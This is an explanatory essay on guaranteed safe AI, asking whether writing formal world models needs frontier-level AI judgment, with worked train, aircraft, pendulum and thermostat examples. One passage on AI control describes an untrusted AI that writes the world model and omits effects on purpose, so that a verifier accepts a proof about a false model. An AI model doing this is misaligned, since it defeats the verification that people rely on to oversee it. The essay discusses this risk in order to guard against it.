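# Does building formal world models require the scientific judgment of the most capable AI?

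## What a formal world model is and why its author matters

A formal world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. It is formal because its language has an exact meaning, so a computer can work out what follows from it without anyone interpreting the wording. The model may be a set of differential equations, a table of states and transitions, or a program that draws random outcomes. Engineers write such models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists write them for epidemics and particle collisions.

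In AI safety, the term belongs to a proposal called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a family of methods with three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in the terms of the world model. The verifier is the program or procedure that checks whether an AI system meets the specification relative to the model. Its result has to be quantitative: a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges as computation grows. The world model has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and where feasible it should allow for more effects than can really occur.

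The paper offers this approach as an alternative to relying on tests. It cites ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release, only for users to get round its safety measures within a day. It also describes the world model as indispensable for most purposes, because without one a verifier can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, while people mostly care about what those outputs cause.

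### A proof about a loudspeaker

Suppose an AI system chooses and mixes music in a living room. The example is based on a remark by David Dalrymple, the framework's joint lead author, that one need not understand music to be confident that sound below 80 decibels is safe for the ears. Kolly and Segerie report the remark in a 2023 account of his ideas. So the specification can be one line: the sound at every listener's ear must stay below 80 decibels.

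The AI system, however, sends electrical signals to a loudspeaker, and the specification has no bearing on those until a world model connects signals to ears. A simple model uses a textbook rule. If the level one metre from the loudspeaker is L₁, the level at r metres is

L(r) = L₁ − 20 log₁₀ r

so each doubling of the distance takes off about 6 decibels. Suppose the modeller adds that no listener comes nearer than two metres. A system that caps L₁ at 86 decibels then meets the specification, since 86 − 6.02 = 79.98. The verifier confirms the cap and the arithmetic, and the proof is complete.

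Suppose a child sits with her head 25 centimetres from the loudspeaker. By the same formula, she hears 98 decibels. The proof is valid, but its assumption about where people sit was false. The formula may be false too. It holds for a small source in open air, but in a tiled room echoes make the level fall more slowly with distance, so even a listener at two metres may hear more than 80 decibels. Rechecking the proof would not reveal either error.

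A more cautious modeller could leave the listener's position open. This is called nondeterminism. The model gives the options no probabilities, so a proof must cover every one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for human behaviour, because a model that predicted people accurately would amount to an artificial general intelligence. But if an ear may come within ten centimetres, the cap drops to 60 decibels at one metre, roughly the level of conversation, and the music is faint. No rule determines which of these models suits the living room. Choosing takes scientific judgment, the ability to decide which variables, laws and assumptions fit a purpose. A model is adequate if it is true enough, in the respects the specification depends on, for a proof about it to hold in the world.

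Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation of how doubt about the model weakens a proof's guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The verifier cannot supply ε, so it must come from whoever judges the model, and a more rigorous proof will not reduce it.

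### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues arrange the ways of obtaining a world model on a scale from 0 to 5. The version below condenses their wording and uses some simpler examples.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world lie unstated in the training data and the system's design | A chatbot that its maker has only tested |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose inner workings nobody can read | The learned model inside MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program |
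| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by seeing whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed | A neural network that samples rival causal theories according to their probability given the data |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have audited in full | A traffic simulation that a language model wrote and engineers then read line by line |
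| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws, meaning that they leave out detail but no possible behaviour | A model of a computer chip derived, layer by layer, from the physics of its parts |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that a sorting routine returns a sorted list whatever the input |

The scale ranks approaches by how much safety they would give if they succeeded, not by difficulty, and it doesn't cover who can write the models. Its placement of hand-built models, which include epidemic simulators, at level 4 or 5 is also odd. Nobody has derived an epidemic simulator from fundamental physics, so by the scale's own definitions such a simulator belongs at level 3, where its credibility depends on the experts who audited it.

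One system can combine levels. A designer might require level 5 for the sensors and accept something weaker wherever the system deals with people. This flexibility matters because hand-building may fail, the authors concede, for systems in direct contact with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. They write that a machine must learn or generate the model in those cases. They suggest that large language models could write it as a probabilistic program, which people can read, and they expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges.

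### How the AI's judgment comes back in

The framework is attractive because it lets people use an AI system they do not trust. It does not specify how developers produce the system, and its guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the system's internals. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple compared unsafe AI to uranium. He described engineers putting the AI in a containment vessel, having it produce a piece of software along with a proof, and taking the software out only once they have the proof.

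This works as long as the world model comes from a source other than the AI being checked. If only the strongest AI available can write the model, that AI picks the variables, laws and assumptions, so people who declined to trust its outputs must still trust its account of what those outputs do. If it omits the echo, by mistake or on purpose, the verifier accepts a valid proof about a room with no echo, even though the real room has one.

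Proof search inside a fixed model carries no such risk. Once the model and the specification are settled, a small program can decide whether a proposed proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a program takes a few hundred lines of human-written code. They liken the search to finding a needle in a haystack, which is far harder than confirming that something is a needle.

A standard example from control engineering is proving that a crane's controller always brings a swinging load to rest. An engineer can do this by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at rest, positive everywhere else, and falling along every motion the equations permit, much as friction drains a pendulum's energy. Finding one may take a very capable AI, but checking it only means confirming a few inequalities, whoever proposed it. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which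 Dalrymple wrote under his online name, davidad, proposes the same arrangement, in which AI helpers may affect how much work a check takes but never its correctness.

The checker takes the crane's equations as given, though, and cannot test them against the real crane. If the equations overstate the friction, every inequality can hold while the real load goes on swinging. Nora Ammann, who now directs the British research programme that Dalrymple founded, argued in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them as proof search scales up. She concluded that people must understand and audit both. Her programme assumes that AI can speed up this work without anyone trusting it blindly, but she adds that how much faster AI can make it still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are.

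### Three meanings of "frontier-level"

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI systems at a given date. People who ask whether writing world models takes frontier-level ability may mean any of three thresholds.

"The scientific judgment of the most capable AI" may mean ability above that of the best human experts. If a world model required that, no team of scientists could write it, and they would struggle to review it. A model could also be beyond a human team only because of its size. A model of a national power grid, for example, may take more hours than any team has, even though each piece is routine for an engineer. An AI that supplied those hours would not need more insight than the engineer.

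Or they may mean ability equal to that of the best AI of the day. This threshold rises as AI improves, so a cheap system may be able to do a job that only the leading system could do three years earlier, in 2023. This has already changed plans for the field. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the British research agency had given up funding a team to develop specialised AI for the work because he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon by default.

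The most important threshold for safety is the level at which an AI is itself dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues borrow a scale from the AI company Anthropic. An ASL-2 system, at the second level, shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving instructions for biological weapons that are too unreliable to be very useful. An ASL-3 system substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or acts autonomously at a low level. Dalrymple and colleagues summarise ASL-4 and above as human-level intelligence and beyond. They think an AI below ASL-4 could take over much of the proof work at close to expert level. Its developers would let it interact only with a theorem prover and train it only on mathematics and computer science, so that it learned little about the outside world.

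An AI that writes a world model cannot work under that restriction, because to describe a hospital or a virus it has to know about hospitals or viruses. The paper's safest proposal for automating proof, at least in its simple form, therefore cannot be applied to that AI.

The answer can depend on the threshold. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues judged that many current language models were at ASL-2, so a task might then have required the best AI in existence without requiring a dangerous one. A task might also require a dangerous AI but not the best one. For example, they propose a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, and its world model has to relate molecular structure to disease. Human specialists already have much of that knowledge, so the model's author need not outdo them, but the same knowledge would help someone make a pathogen.

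### How good the model has to be

The view that modelling needs something near the strongest AI is clearest in the early form of Dalrymple's own plan. Kolly and Segerie, whose account he proofread, assigned the work to "near-AGI-level language models", systems that come close to matching people across most intellectual tasks. These would combine human knowledge into a single model covering many scales, from quantum chemistry upwards, while humans verified it line by line. The plan depended on what they called the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, which holds that people can build a simulation precise enough for good behaviour inside it to ensure good behaviour outside, and efficient enough to train an AI on. They saw reason to doubt this because the simulation might need a large portion of all human knowledge, much of which exists in no computable form, and because nobody knew how much of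 the biosphere and civilization it would have to include. Dalrymple agreed that this would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects, though he thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie listed the dependence on near-AGI as a weakness, because a plan that developers can complete only when they are very close to AGI may come too late.

Joar Skalse, the 2024 paper's other lead author, argues that the world model need not predict as well as the AI it constrains. It has to predict only the variables that matter to the specification, across the range of outputs that the AI may produce, and humans need not build it themselves. He points to proofs that people already rely on. Cryptographers prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without a predictive model of its users, and engineers show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength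 without modelling the climate. The 2024 paper makes a related argument from chess. The rules are much simpler than any program that plays well, so a model of the game can be complete and still be far less capable than the player.

The loudspeaker example supports Skalse's argument. Its model contains no theory of music, and an AI composer would have to respect the cap however brilliant it was. Chess is weaker support because its rules are given, whereas a modeller has to work out the rules of a hospital. Modelling "only the variables that matter" can also be difficult. If the specification is that no person comes to harm, the relevant variable can depend on almost anything, and predicting it may be as hard as predicting the world. Skalse accepts that ambitious specifications may need much more detailed models. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the models are meant to do. Kolly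 and Segerie described a plan for steering the world through a dangerous period, while Skalse's examples are a protocol and a bridge.

Skalse also raises the case of proving whether a given chemical is harmful to swallow, which falls between those extremes. No one has a computational model of the human body detailed enough for that. He thinks AI tools could plausibly help create one in the not too distant future, and that it would support useful proofs about AI systems that design drugs, even where those systems have learned many things the model leaves out.

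Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reason for believing that accurate enough models are possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can make complicated plans and carry them out reliably. They reason that if such an AI can exist, so can a sufficiently accurate model of the world it acts in. This gives some support to the claim that such models are feasible, but it shows only that the dangerous AI would be a competent modeller, and that is the author the framework's designers would least like to depend on.

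## How models of aircraft and trains were built and verified

Human experts have written formal world models of trains and aircraft by hand and used computers to check the proofs. Their papers are detailed enough to show which steps followed from a rule and which required someone to make a decision.

A train under automatic control is a hybrid system, which means it combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. Its speed changes smoothly, but its computer switches the brakes on at a single instant. A model therefore needs differential equations for the motion, such as how far the train rolls, and program steps for the decisions, such as when to brake.

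The studies below all use differential dynamic logic, a formal language that the computer scientist André Platzer developed for such systems. A model in this language looks like a short computer program whose steps can include differential equations. Other steps leave a choice open, such as "pick any acceleration between full braking and full power". The program may repeat any number of times, and a safety theorem states that the specification holds after every possible run. The theorem prover KeYmaera, or its successor KeYmaera X, checks the proof.

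### One train and the end of its track

The European Train Control System is a standard for keeping trains apart. At level 3, a control centre radios each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel up to a certain point. The centre extends the authority as the train ahead moves on. *European Train Control System* (Platzer and Quesel, 2009) turned the official prose specification into a formal model.

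Platzer and Quesel first had to decide how much of the railway to include. They proved that trains cannot collide if each one stays inside its authority and the authorities never overlap, so the model needs only one train and the control centre. Gates and switches appear only as reasons for the centre to refuse to extend a train's authority. The proof is simple, but Platzer and Quesel had no rule directing them to look for this shortcut. The shortcut also leaves some requirements outside the model, such as that the centre knows where the back of each train is and that the gates work.

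They then chose the specification, which requires that the train's speed not exceed a permitted speed d once it has reached the end point. This limit is zero where the train has to stop and higher where it only has to slow down, for example for a tunnel. They treated short spells above the recommended speed as harmless, which is a judgment about railways that they did not prove.

The equations of motion came next. Speed is the rate of change of position, acceleration is the rate of change of speed, and acceleration can take any value from −b (full braking) to A (full power). The model leaves out slope, wind and the workings of the engine. A much more detailed model of the train's speed controller already existed, but Platzer and Quesel considered it too difficult to use directly at this stage. They later proved that the simple train can match every movement of the detailed one, arriving at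 the same place at the same time, which makes the simple model a sound abstraction of the detailed one. Their decision to use the simple model was therefore a judgment that they later supported with a proof, although the proof doesn't show whether the detailed model fits a real train.

The computer reads its sensors at intervals and the brakes take time to act, so the model also lets the train continue for up to ε seconds after each decision.

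The train model built from the official specification turned out to be unsafe. The specification does not state how early the train has to start braking, and with a poor choice the train runs past its limit. By the paper's count, more than two million passengers a day would depend on that choice.

### How early the train has to brake

The safe distance follows from the worst case. The train is travelling at speed v, the remaining track is only just sufficient, and the next decision will take effect in ε seconds. Until then the train may accelerate at A. It covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. It then brakes at rate b down to the permitted speed d, which takes another ((v + Aε)² − d²)/(2b). Adding the two distances and regrouping the terms gives

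safe distance = (v² − d²)/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term is the ordinary braking distance from speed v. The second accounts for the delay, including both the track used up while the train is still accelerating and the extra braking needed to shed the speed it gained. Platzer and Quesel remark that the formula was not obvious from the model and became easy to explain only after they had found it. They also proved that it is exact, meaning that with any smaller margin the train would break its limit in some situation.

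Suppose, for example, that a train travelling at 40 metres per second (144 km/h) has to stop completely, so d = 0. It brakes at 1 m/s², accelerates at 0.5 m/s² and has a reaction time of one second. The first term is 1,600/2 = 800 metres and the second is 1.5 × 40.25, or about 60 metres, so the train has to start braking about 860 metres before the end of its authority.

If the rails are wet and the true braking rate is 0.7 metres per second squared, the same formula gives a stopping distance of about 1,212 metres. The train's computer uses a rate of 1, so it starts braking only 860 metres before the end point. The train passes the end point at about 80 km/h and stops some 350 metres beyond it. If another train is standing in that stretch, they collide. The proof is still valid, because it covers a train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared.

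Platzer and Quesel partly addressed this in a second version of the model, where wind, friction and similar disturbances may weaken the braking or strengthen the acceleration by up to an amount u. The formula for the safe distance stays the same, except that b − u replaces b and A + u replaces A. If u is 0.3, the safe distance in the example is about 1,229 metres, which is enough for the wet rails. But u is an input that someone who knows rails and brakes has to choose. A cautious choice makes trains brake earlier, so they need more track between them.

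### What the American freight model added

The 2009 equations assume level track and brakes that reach full force as soon as they take effect. *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model* (Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) covers freight trains in the United States, for which neither assumption is realistic. Each earlier verified model of train motion left out at least two of the four effects in the table.

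| Effect | How the model represents it | What prompted the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | A force proportional to the train's weight and the gradient beneath it | A train whose controller ignores a downhill slope can roll past its stopping point |
| Air-brake delay | A braking force that rises steadily until it reaches its maximum | Air pressure takes time to travel along the brake pipe, so a controller that expects full braking at once starts too late |
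| Rolling and air resistance | The Davis equation, a standard railway formula with a constant part, a part that grows with speed and a part that grows with its square | Leaving it out is safe, but the train then stops too early |
| Curves | A force proportional to weight and average curvature | Leaving it out is safe, for the same reason |

The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates American railways, had already published a list of these forces, with coefficients estimated from test runs and industry standards, so Kabra and her co-authors did not have to discover them. They did have to judge which effects they could simplify and in which direction. Resistance always slows a train, so a model that sets it to zero overestimates the stopping distance, which is safe, while a model that sets a downhill slope to zero underestimates it, which is unsafe.

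Slope was another difficulty, because a single proof was meant to cover every railway and the hills could not be known in advance. The first controller assumes the steepest permitted descent everywhere. If that descent accelerates the train by m, the formula for the safe distance again keeps its form, with b − m replacing b and A + m replacing A. On a gradient of 1 per cent, m is about 0.1 metres per second squared, which raises the distance in the earlier example from 860 to about 956 metres.

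This is safe but wasteful on a railway that is mostly flat. The researchers therefore added the fact that railway gradients change gradually, which means the slope a few seconds ahead cannot differ much from the slope now. How much it can differ depends on how far the train travels, which depends on its speed, which depends on the slope. To avoid this circularity, they started from a crude upper limit on speed and used it to tighten the limit on slope. They could have repeated the step for a tighter result, but they stopped after one round because each extra round makes the proof longer and gains less.

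With resistance included, the exact solution of the equations contains a tangent function, and no algorithm can decide every question in arithmetic that includes such functions. The researchers replaced this solution with a polynomial and proved that the resulting controller is still safe. The limits of the proof tool therefore affected the controller's calculation but not the underlying physics.

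The verified train controller was compared with an existing braking algorithm in simulation. A loaded freight train travelling at 60 miles per hour through a dip had to stop before the end of its permitted track, which was set at each of 400 points in turn. The existing algorithm underestimated the stopping distance for 19 of them. At one of these, the train stopped 616 metres short with the algorithm's built-in safety margin and ran almost 3 metres too far without it. The verified controller stopped the train 101 metres short. The simulated train obeyed the same equations as the proof, so the comparison is evidence about the controllers but not about how well the equations fit a real train.

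The proof depends on an easily overlooked assumption that the locomotives are strong enough to hold the train still on the steepest slope. In another simulation, an underpowered train, which the proof does not cover, began to roll down a 3 per cent slope before its air brakes had built up, and it passed a stopping point a short distance ahead. *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023) describes the verified model as symbolic, so that each railway can substitute its own values. Each railway must then also make sure that its trains satisfy the assumptions.

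### Two aircraft and a pilot

ACAS X is a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing for large aircraft. It gives the pilot instructions to change or hold vertical speed, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The instructions come from a huge table of scores, which the system's designers computed by optimisation, with a heavy penalty for near collisions and a small one for disturbing the pilot.

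Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), wrote a separate model of the encounter and compared the advice with it. They extended the work in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). Six numbers describe the two aircraft:

- the horizontal distance between them;
- the other aircraft's height relative to one's own;
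- the speed at which they move relative to each other horizontally;
- the angle of that movement;
- the vertical speed of one's own aircraft;
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft.

The model also records the current instruction. The specification came from ACAS X. A near collision occurs when the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Jeannin and colleagues compare this zone to a hockey puck around one's own aircraft.

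The model represents the pilot with a few numbers taken from earlier research on ACAS X. The pilot starts to obey a first instruction within five seconds, changing vertical speed with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches the required rate. For a strengthened instruction, the pilot responds within three seconds and with at least a third of gravity. Before reacting, the pilot may accelerate in the direction opposite to the advice, up to a limit that is usually half of gravity. The model assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant vertical speed. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions made the verification possible but also weaken the guarantee.

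The researchers used these assumptions to work out, for each instruction, where the other aircraft can be without risk of a near collision. They traced the most dangerous path that an obedient pilot could fly. For "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", this is the lowest path that still complies, which curves while the aircraft gains vertical speed and then becomes a straight line. They moved the puck along this path and counted a position for the other aircraft as safe only if it always lay below the puck or to one side of it. They excluded positions above the path because the pilot may climb faster than the instruction requires. They used KeYmaera X to verify that, within the model, no near collision can follow as long as the other aircraft is in a safe position for each instruction when it is given.

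The system's designers objected that the condition was too strict. ACAS X often gives a mild first instruction that would not prevent a collision on its own, because this avoids alarming the pilot and the system can strengthen or reverse the instruction later. Jeannin and colleagues agreed and defined a weaker condition, "safeable", which an instruction meets if it is safe or if later instructions can still make it safe. The first proof was correct, but its definition of safety did not match how the system was meant to work, which Jeannin and colleagues learned by talking to the designers. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the model, also notes that all these ACAS X models rely on the definition of the safe region.

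### What the comparison with the real tables found

Jeannin and colleagues studied the version known as run 13, whose table held scores for more than 648 billion combinations of values. They checked these combinations on a cluster of ten machines in about eight days. They counted a combination as a counterexample if the table's advice broke the condition but another available instruction would have met it.

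For the stricter condition, the researchers checked the roughly 196 billion states in which the system had previously given the all-clear and found about 15 billion counterexamples, or nearly 8 per cent. They checked the safeable condition against all 648 billion states and found between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the delays and accelerations they assumed for the pilot. Both conditions are deliberately cautious, so some of these counterexamples involve harmless advice.

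Other cases were real faults. In one, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart, closing head-on at 200 feet per second, and will meet in 20 seconds. The first is climbing at 33 feet per second. The second is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second. If both continue, the first will have climbed 660 feet when they meet, and the second will be 560 feet below it. But ACAS X issues a "do not climb" advisory to the first aircraft. If its pilot obeys at once, it levels off after climbing only about 68 feet, and the second aircraft passes some 32 feet above it. Unless the system changes its advice in time, it causes a near collision.

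The ACAS X team had found this fault independently, through simulation, and was already correcting it, which weakens the claim that only a formal model could have revealed it. Still, the formal check covered every stored state, whereas simulations cover only the encounters that someone runs. But the check assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions, and it examined only the stored values, although the real system estimates scores between them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call this part of their work a thorough test, not a verification. They planned to add curved flight paths, vertical acceleration of the other aircraft and sensor errors.

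### How much of the work was modelling

None of these papers reports working hours, so the split between modelling and proof can only be estimated roughly. In the 2009 train study, modelling seems to have taken most of the human effort. People had to supply 54 of the 1,385 proof steps for the twelve results in its table of experiments. Six results, including the main safety theorem for the basic model, needed no human help, and all twelve took about 37 minutes of computer time. Plausibly, four-fifths of this effort went into choosing the model and finding the missing constraints. But the two activities overlapped, because the stopping formula came out of the attempt to prove the train safe.

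In the aircraft study, by contrast, proof may well have taken half the work or more. Jeannin and colleagues report that most of the proof effort went into simplifying arithmetic, since the formulas had up to 18 variables and the automatic methods were too slow. They also had to write each safe region in two forms, one suited to the proof and one that a computer could check quickly against the table, and prove the two equivalent.

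For the freight trains, the split was probably closer to even. Kabra and her co-authors took the physics from the regulator, but they designed several controllers by hand, and the air-brake proof needed 14 conditions that stay true while the train is driving freely. In a talk on the project, *Train Verification and Control Envelope Synthesis*, Kabra (2023) called the case study "human effort intensive" and then turned to methods for automating such designs.

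### Why trains and aircraft suited the method

The mechanics were already known. Newton's laws describe a braking train well, and when the acceleration is constant they give formulas that a theorem prover can handle. The models also needed few variables: position, speed and acceleration for the basic train, and six numbers and an instruction for an encounter between two aircraft. The physics would be familiar to an undergraduate engineer, but it still took expert skill to find simplifications that were both safe and provable.

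People had designed the surroundings, which helped at least as much. A train cannot leave its track, and the control centre tells it where to stop. Apart from the all-clear, ACAS X can give a single pilot facing a single intruder only 16 instructions, each specifying a range of vertical speeds. Even the pilot in the model has a narrow task, which earlier researchers had summarised as a delay and an acceleration.

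Regulators had also made some of the hardest choices before the modellers began. The aviation authority's system came with a definition of a near collision, and the railway authority had published the forces that act on a freight train. The railway authority also has a procedure for deciding whether a braking model is good enough. Lauby (2020), as the agency's chief safety officer, told its staff that a railway could replace live braking tests with a laboratory model only if it had demonstrated the model's accuracy and validated it to the agency's satisfaction. Such a procedure can check numbers like the braking rate b in the stopping formula.

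## Choosing what the model represents

Before writing any equations, a modeller must choose which features of the world to make variables, how finely to describe them, and which false assumptions to accept for simplicity. In their model of the European train, Platzer and Quesel included position, speed and acceleration, left out the engine, and assumed the brakes reach full force instantly.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to be at least detailed enough to express the specification, so a rule about temperature needs a model that includes temperature. Beyond that minimum, they say, a more abstract model can make the specification easier to write and the proof easier to find, but its predictions may become less accurate.

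### Leaving out and distorting

Abstraction means leaving detail out of a model, while idealization means simplifying it by including something the modeller knows is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* (Frigg and Hartmann, revised 2025) calls these Aristotelian and Galilean idealization. A model that gives the planets' positions over time and omits their other properties is an abstraction. A model of an ice rink with no friction is an idealization, since real ice has a little. Many models involve both. The planetary model, for example, usually also treats the planets as perfect spheres.

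Philosophers disagree about whether an abstraction can be false. Some hold that leaving a feature out of a model doesn't imply that the feature is absent, so what remains is true but incomplete. Others count a model as an abstraction even if it is false because it omits a cause that matters.

This affects formal models directly, because an equation of motion that omits a force treats that force as zero. If the equation for a train has no term for wind, the theorem prover works out the motion of a train in still air. Omitting the train's colour is harmless because colour doesn't affect its motion. To avoid assuming still air, the modeller has to include a term for the wind and let its value vary, as Platzer and Quesel did with their disturbance u.

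Modellers also idealize for different reasons, and the reason affects whether the falsehood should eventually go. The philosopher Michael Weisberg distinguished three kinds in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), which Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, summarise and extend:

- Galilean idealization makes a problem easy enough to compute. Scientists should remove the distortion once better computers or mathematics allow it.
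- Minimalist idealization keeps only the causes that make a difference. Boyle's law for gases ignores collisions between molecules, because in a low-pressure gas they do not change the prediction. Scientists have no reason to put them back.
- Multiple-models idealization uses several incompatible models because no single one serves every purpose. The US National Weather Service forecasts with three.

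Rohwer and Rice add a fourth kind, for models that describe no particular system. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, in which "hawks" fight over food or territory until one is injured or retreats, and "doves" give way. The game's population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Biologists use the game to show that natural selection acting on individuals could produce restraint in fights, and making it more realistic would not help them.

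A safety proof cannot rest on a model of that fourth kind, because the proof has to be about a particular system. Minimalist idealization can support a proof only if, in every situation the proof covers, the omitted cause does not affect whether the system meets the specification. Boyle's law, for example, may be accurate enough for a gas at low pressure but misleading for a highly compressed one.

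### Exact laws and real objects

Taking the equations from established physics does not settle these choices. *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, an essay in Cartwright's 1983 book *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, argues that the fundamental laws describe highly idealized objects in models, contrary to the common view that laws of nature describe facts about reality.

Newton's second law relates force to acceleration without specifying which forces act. To apply it to the Earth and the Sun, a physicist specifies gravity as the force and imagines two uniform spheres in otherwise empty space. The law is exactly true of those spheres, but the real Earth bulges at the equator and has a moon. Cartwright wrote that theories are not "vending machines" that deliver a model when someone inserts a problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the modeller often needs detailed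 knowledge of materials and methods of approximation that the theory does not supply.

Realists reply that a good model is approximately true and that scientists can bring it closer to the truth by removing idealizations. Cartwright sees no reason to assume that such corrections will always improve a model. A safety proof requires only an adequate model, so it does not depend on who is right about laws in general.

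### How wrong the pendulum formula is

An ideal pendulum is a point mass on a weightless string, swinging without friction. If L is the length of the string, g the acceleration due to gravity and θ the angle from the vertical, then

angular acceleration = −(g/L) sin θ

This equation is awkward to solve, so textbooks replace sin θ with θ, measured in radians. The two are equal only at zero. With the replacement, the pendulum has a period of

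T₀ = 2π√(L/g)

This is about two seconds for a one-metre pendulum, however wide the swing. The true period is longer. Because sin θ is smaller than θ, gravity pulls the mass back less strongly than the simplified equation implies. If the swing reaches an angle θ₀ on each side, the period is

T = T₀(1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …)

At 30 degrees, the true period is about 1.7 per cent longer than the formula gives, and at 90 degrees it is 18 per cent longer. An error of 1.7 per cent hardly matters to someone pushing a child on a swing. But if a clockmaker used the formula to set the length of a pendulum that swings 30 degrees each way, the clock would lose about 25 minutes a day.

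As with the freight trains, the direction of the error can matter as much as its size. Suppose a one-metre pendulum, released from 90 degrees, swings across a doorway. Someone who steps through just after it passes has half a period before it returns. The formula gives 1.00 seconds, but the true figure is 1.18, so the person has more time than predicted. The formula also predicts that the pendulum first passes 0.50 seconds after release, when it actually passes at 0.59 seconds. A robot that relies on this prediction and enters at 0.55 seconds will be in the doorway when the pendulum arrives.

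So the same false equation can be adequate for one specification and dangerous for another, but there are still objective grounds for choosing. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, discuss the same replacement of sin θ in astronomy. There, whether the error is acceptable depends on how accurately astronomers can measure positions in the sky.

Luo and Chua also describe a way to check some idealizations by rule. The modeller places the idealized model in a family of more realistic ones and tests whether the difference vanishes as some quantity shrinks. The pendulum passes, because T approaches T₀ as the swing gets smaller. So does the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them. The van der Waals equation adds a constant for each:

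(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a represents the forces between molecules and b their size. As both approach zero, the equation reduces to the ideal gas law, and the extra terms indicate that the ideal law works best at low pressure and high temperature.

This check is not always possible, because some idealizations are too interdependent to vary one at a time. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, points where gravity becomes infinite. Physicists long suspected that the singularities resulted from assuming symmetry, but they had no practical way to relax that assumption gradually. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking used different mathematics to prove that singularities arise in general relativity under much broader conditions. To do this, they had to redefine a singularity as a path through space and time that ends and cannot be extended.

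### Testing an abstraction

A stricter test applies when a modeller has a detailed model and wants to replace it with a simpler one. Dalrymple and colleagues state it in a footnote. Let X be the set of states in the detailed model, and let f be the rule that takes each state to what may come next. Let A and g be the states and the rule of the simpler model. A relation, a, links each detailed state to the simple states that describe it. The simpler model is a sound abstraction if

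f ⨟ a ⪯ a ⨟ g

The symbol ⨟ means "followed by", and ⪯ means that the right-hand side covers everything on the left. The formula says that any result of running the detailed model for one step and then simplifying must also be a possible result of simplifying first and then running the simple model for one step. In the footnote, f and g give probabilities for the next state, but the example below only lists which states are possible.

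If the condition holds at every step, every run of the detailed model has a matching run in the simple one. A proof that the simple model never reaches a forbidden state then also applies to the detailed model, as long as the simplification never maps a forbidden state to a permitted one.

Suppose the specification is that a room must never be hotter than 24°C. The detailed model has two variables, the air temperature T and the radiator temperature R, and it is 10 degrees outside. While the heating is off, the air changes every five minutes according to

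next T = T + 0.03(R − T) − 0.03(T − 10)

The first added term is heat from the radiator, and the second is heat lost outdoors. In the same five minutes, the radiator's temperature moves a fifth of the way towards the air temperature.

A modeller reduces all this to three states: cold (below 18 degrees), fine (18 to 24) and hot (above 24). It seems obvious that a fine room with the heating off can only stay fine or turn cold, so the model allows only those two outcomes.

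But if the heating goes off when the air is at 23.8 degrees and the radiator is still at 60, the air keeps warming. Over the next five minutes it gains 1.09 degrees from the radiator and loses 0.41 to the outdoors, which takes it to about 24.5. In the detailed model, the room has gone from fine to hot, a transition that the simple model doesn't allow. The abstraction is therefore unsound, and someone relying on it could "prove" that an overheating room is safe.

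The modeller could allow the transition from fine to hot. The abstraction would then be sound but useless, because an unheated room in the model could overheat at any time. Narrower air temperature bands would not help, because a model that omits the radiator must allow for the radiator being hot at every step.

The repair is a new variable that records whether the radiator is above 38 degrees. At 38 degrees, the radiator gives a room at 24 degrees as much heat as the room loses outdoors. If the radiator is at or below that temperature, a fine room cannot become hot, and the radiator cannot warm up again by itself. The new model is enough to prove that the room will not overheat while the heating stays off.

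### What a computer can repair

Once the detailed model exists, a computer can check soundness mechanically. In the room example, it solves a few inequalities to find any values of T and R that break the condition.

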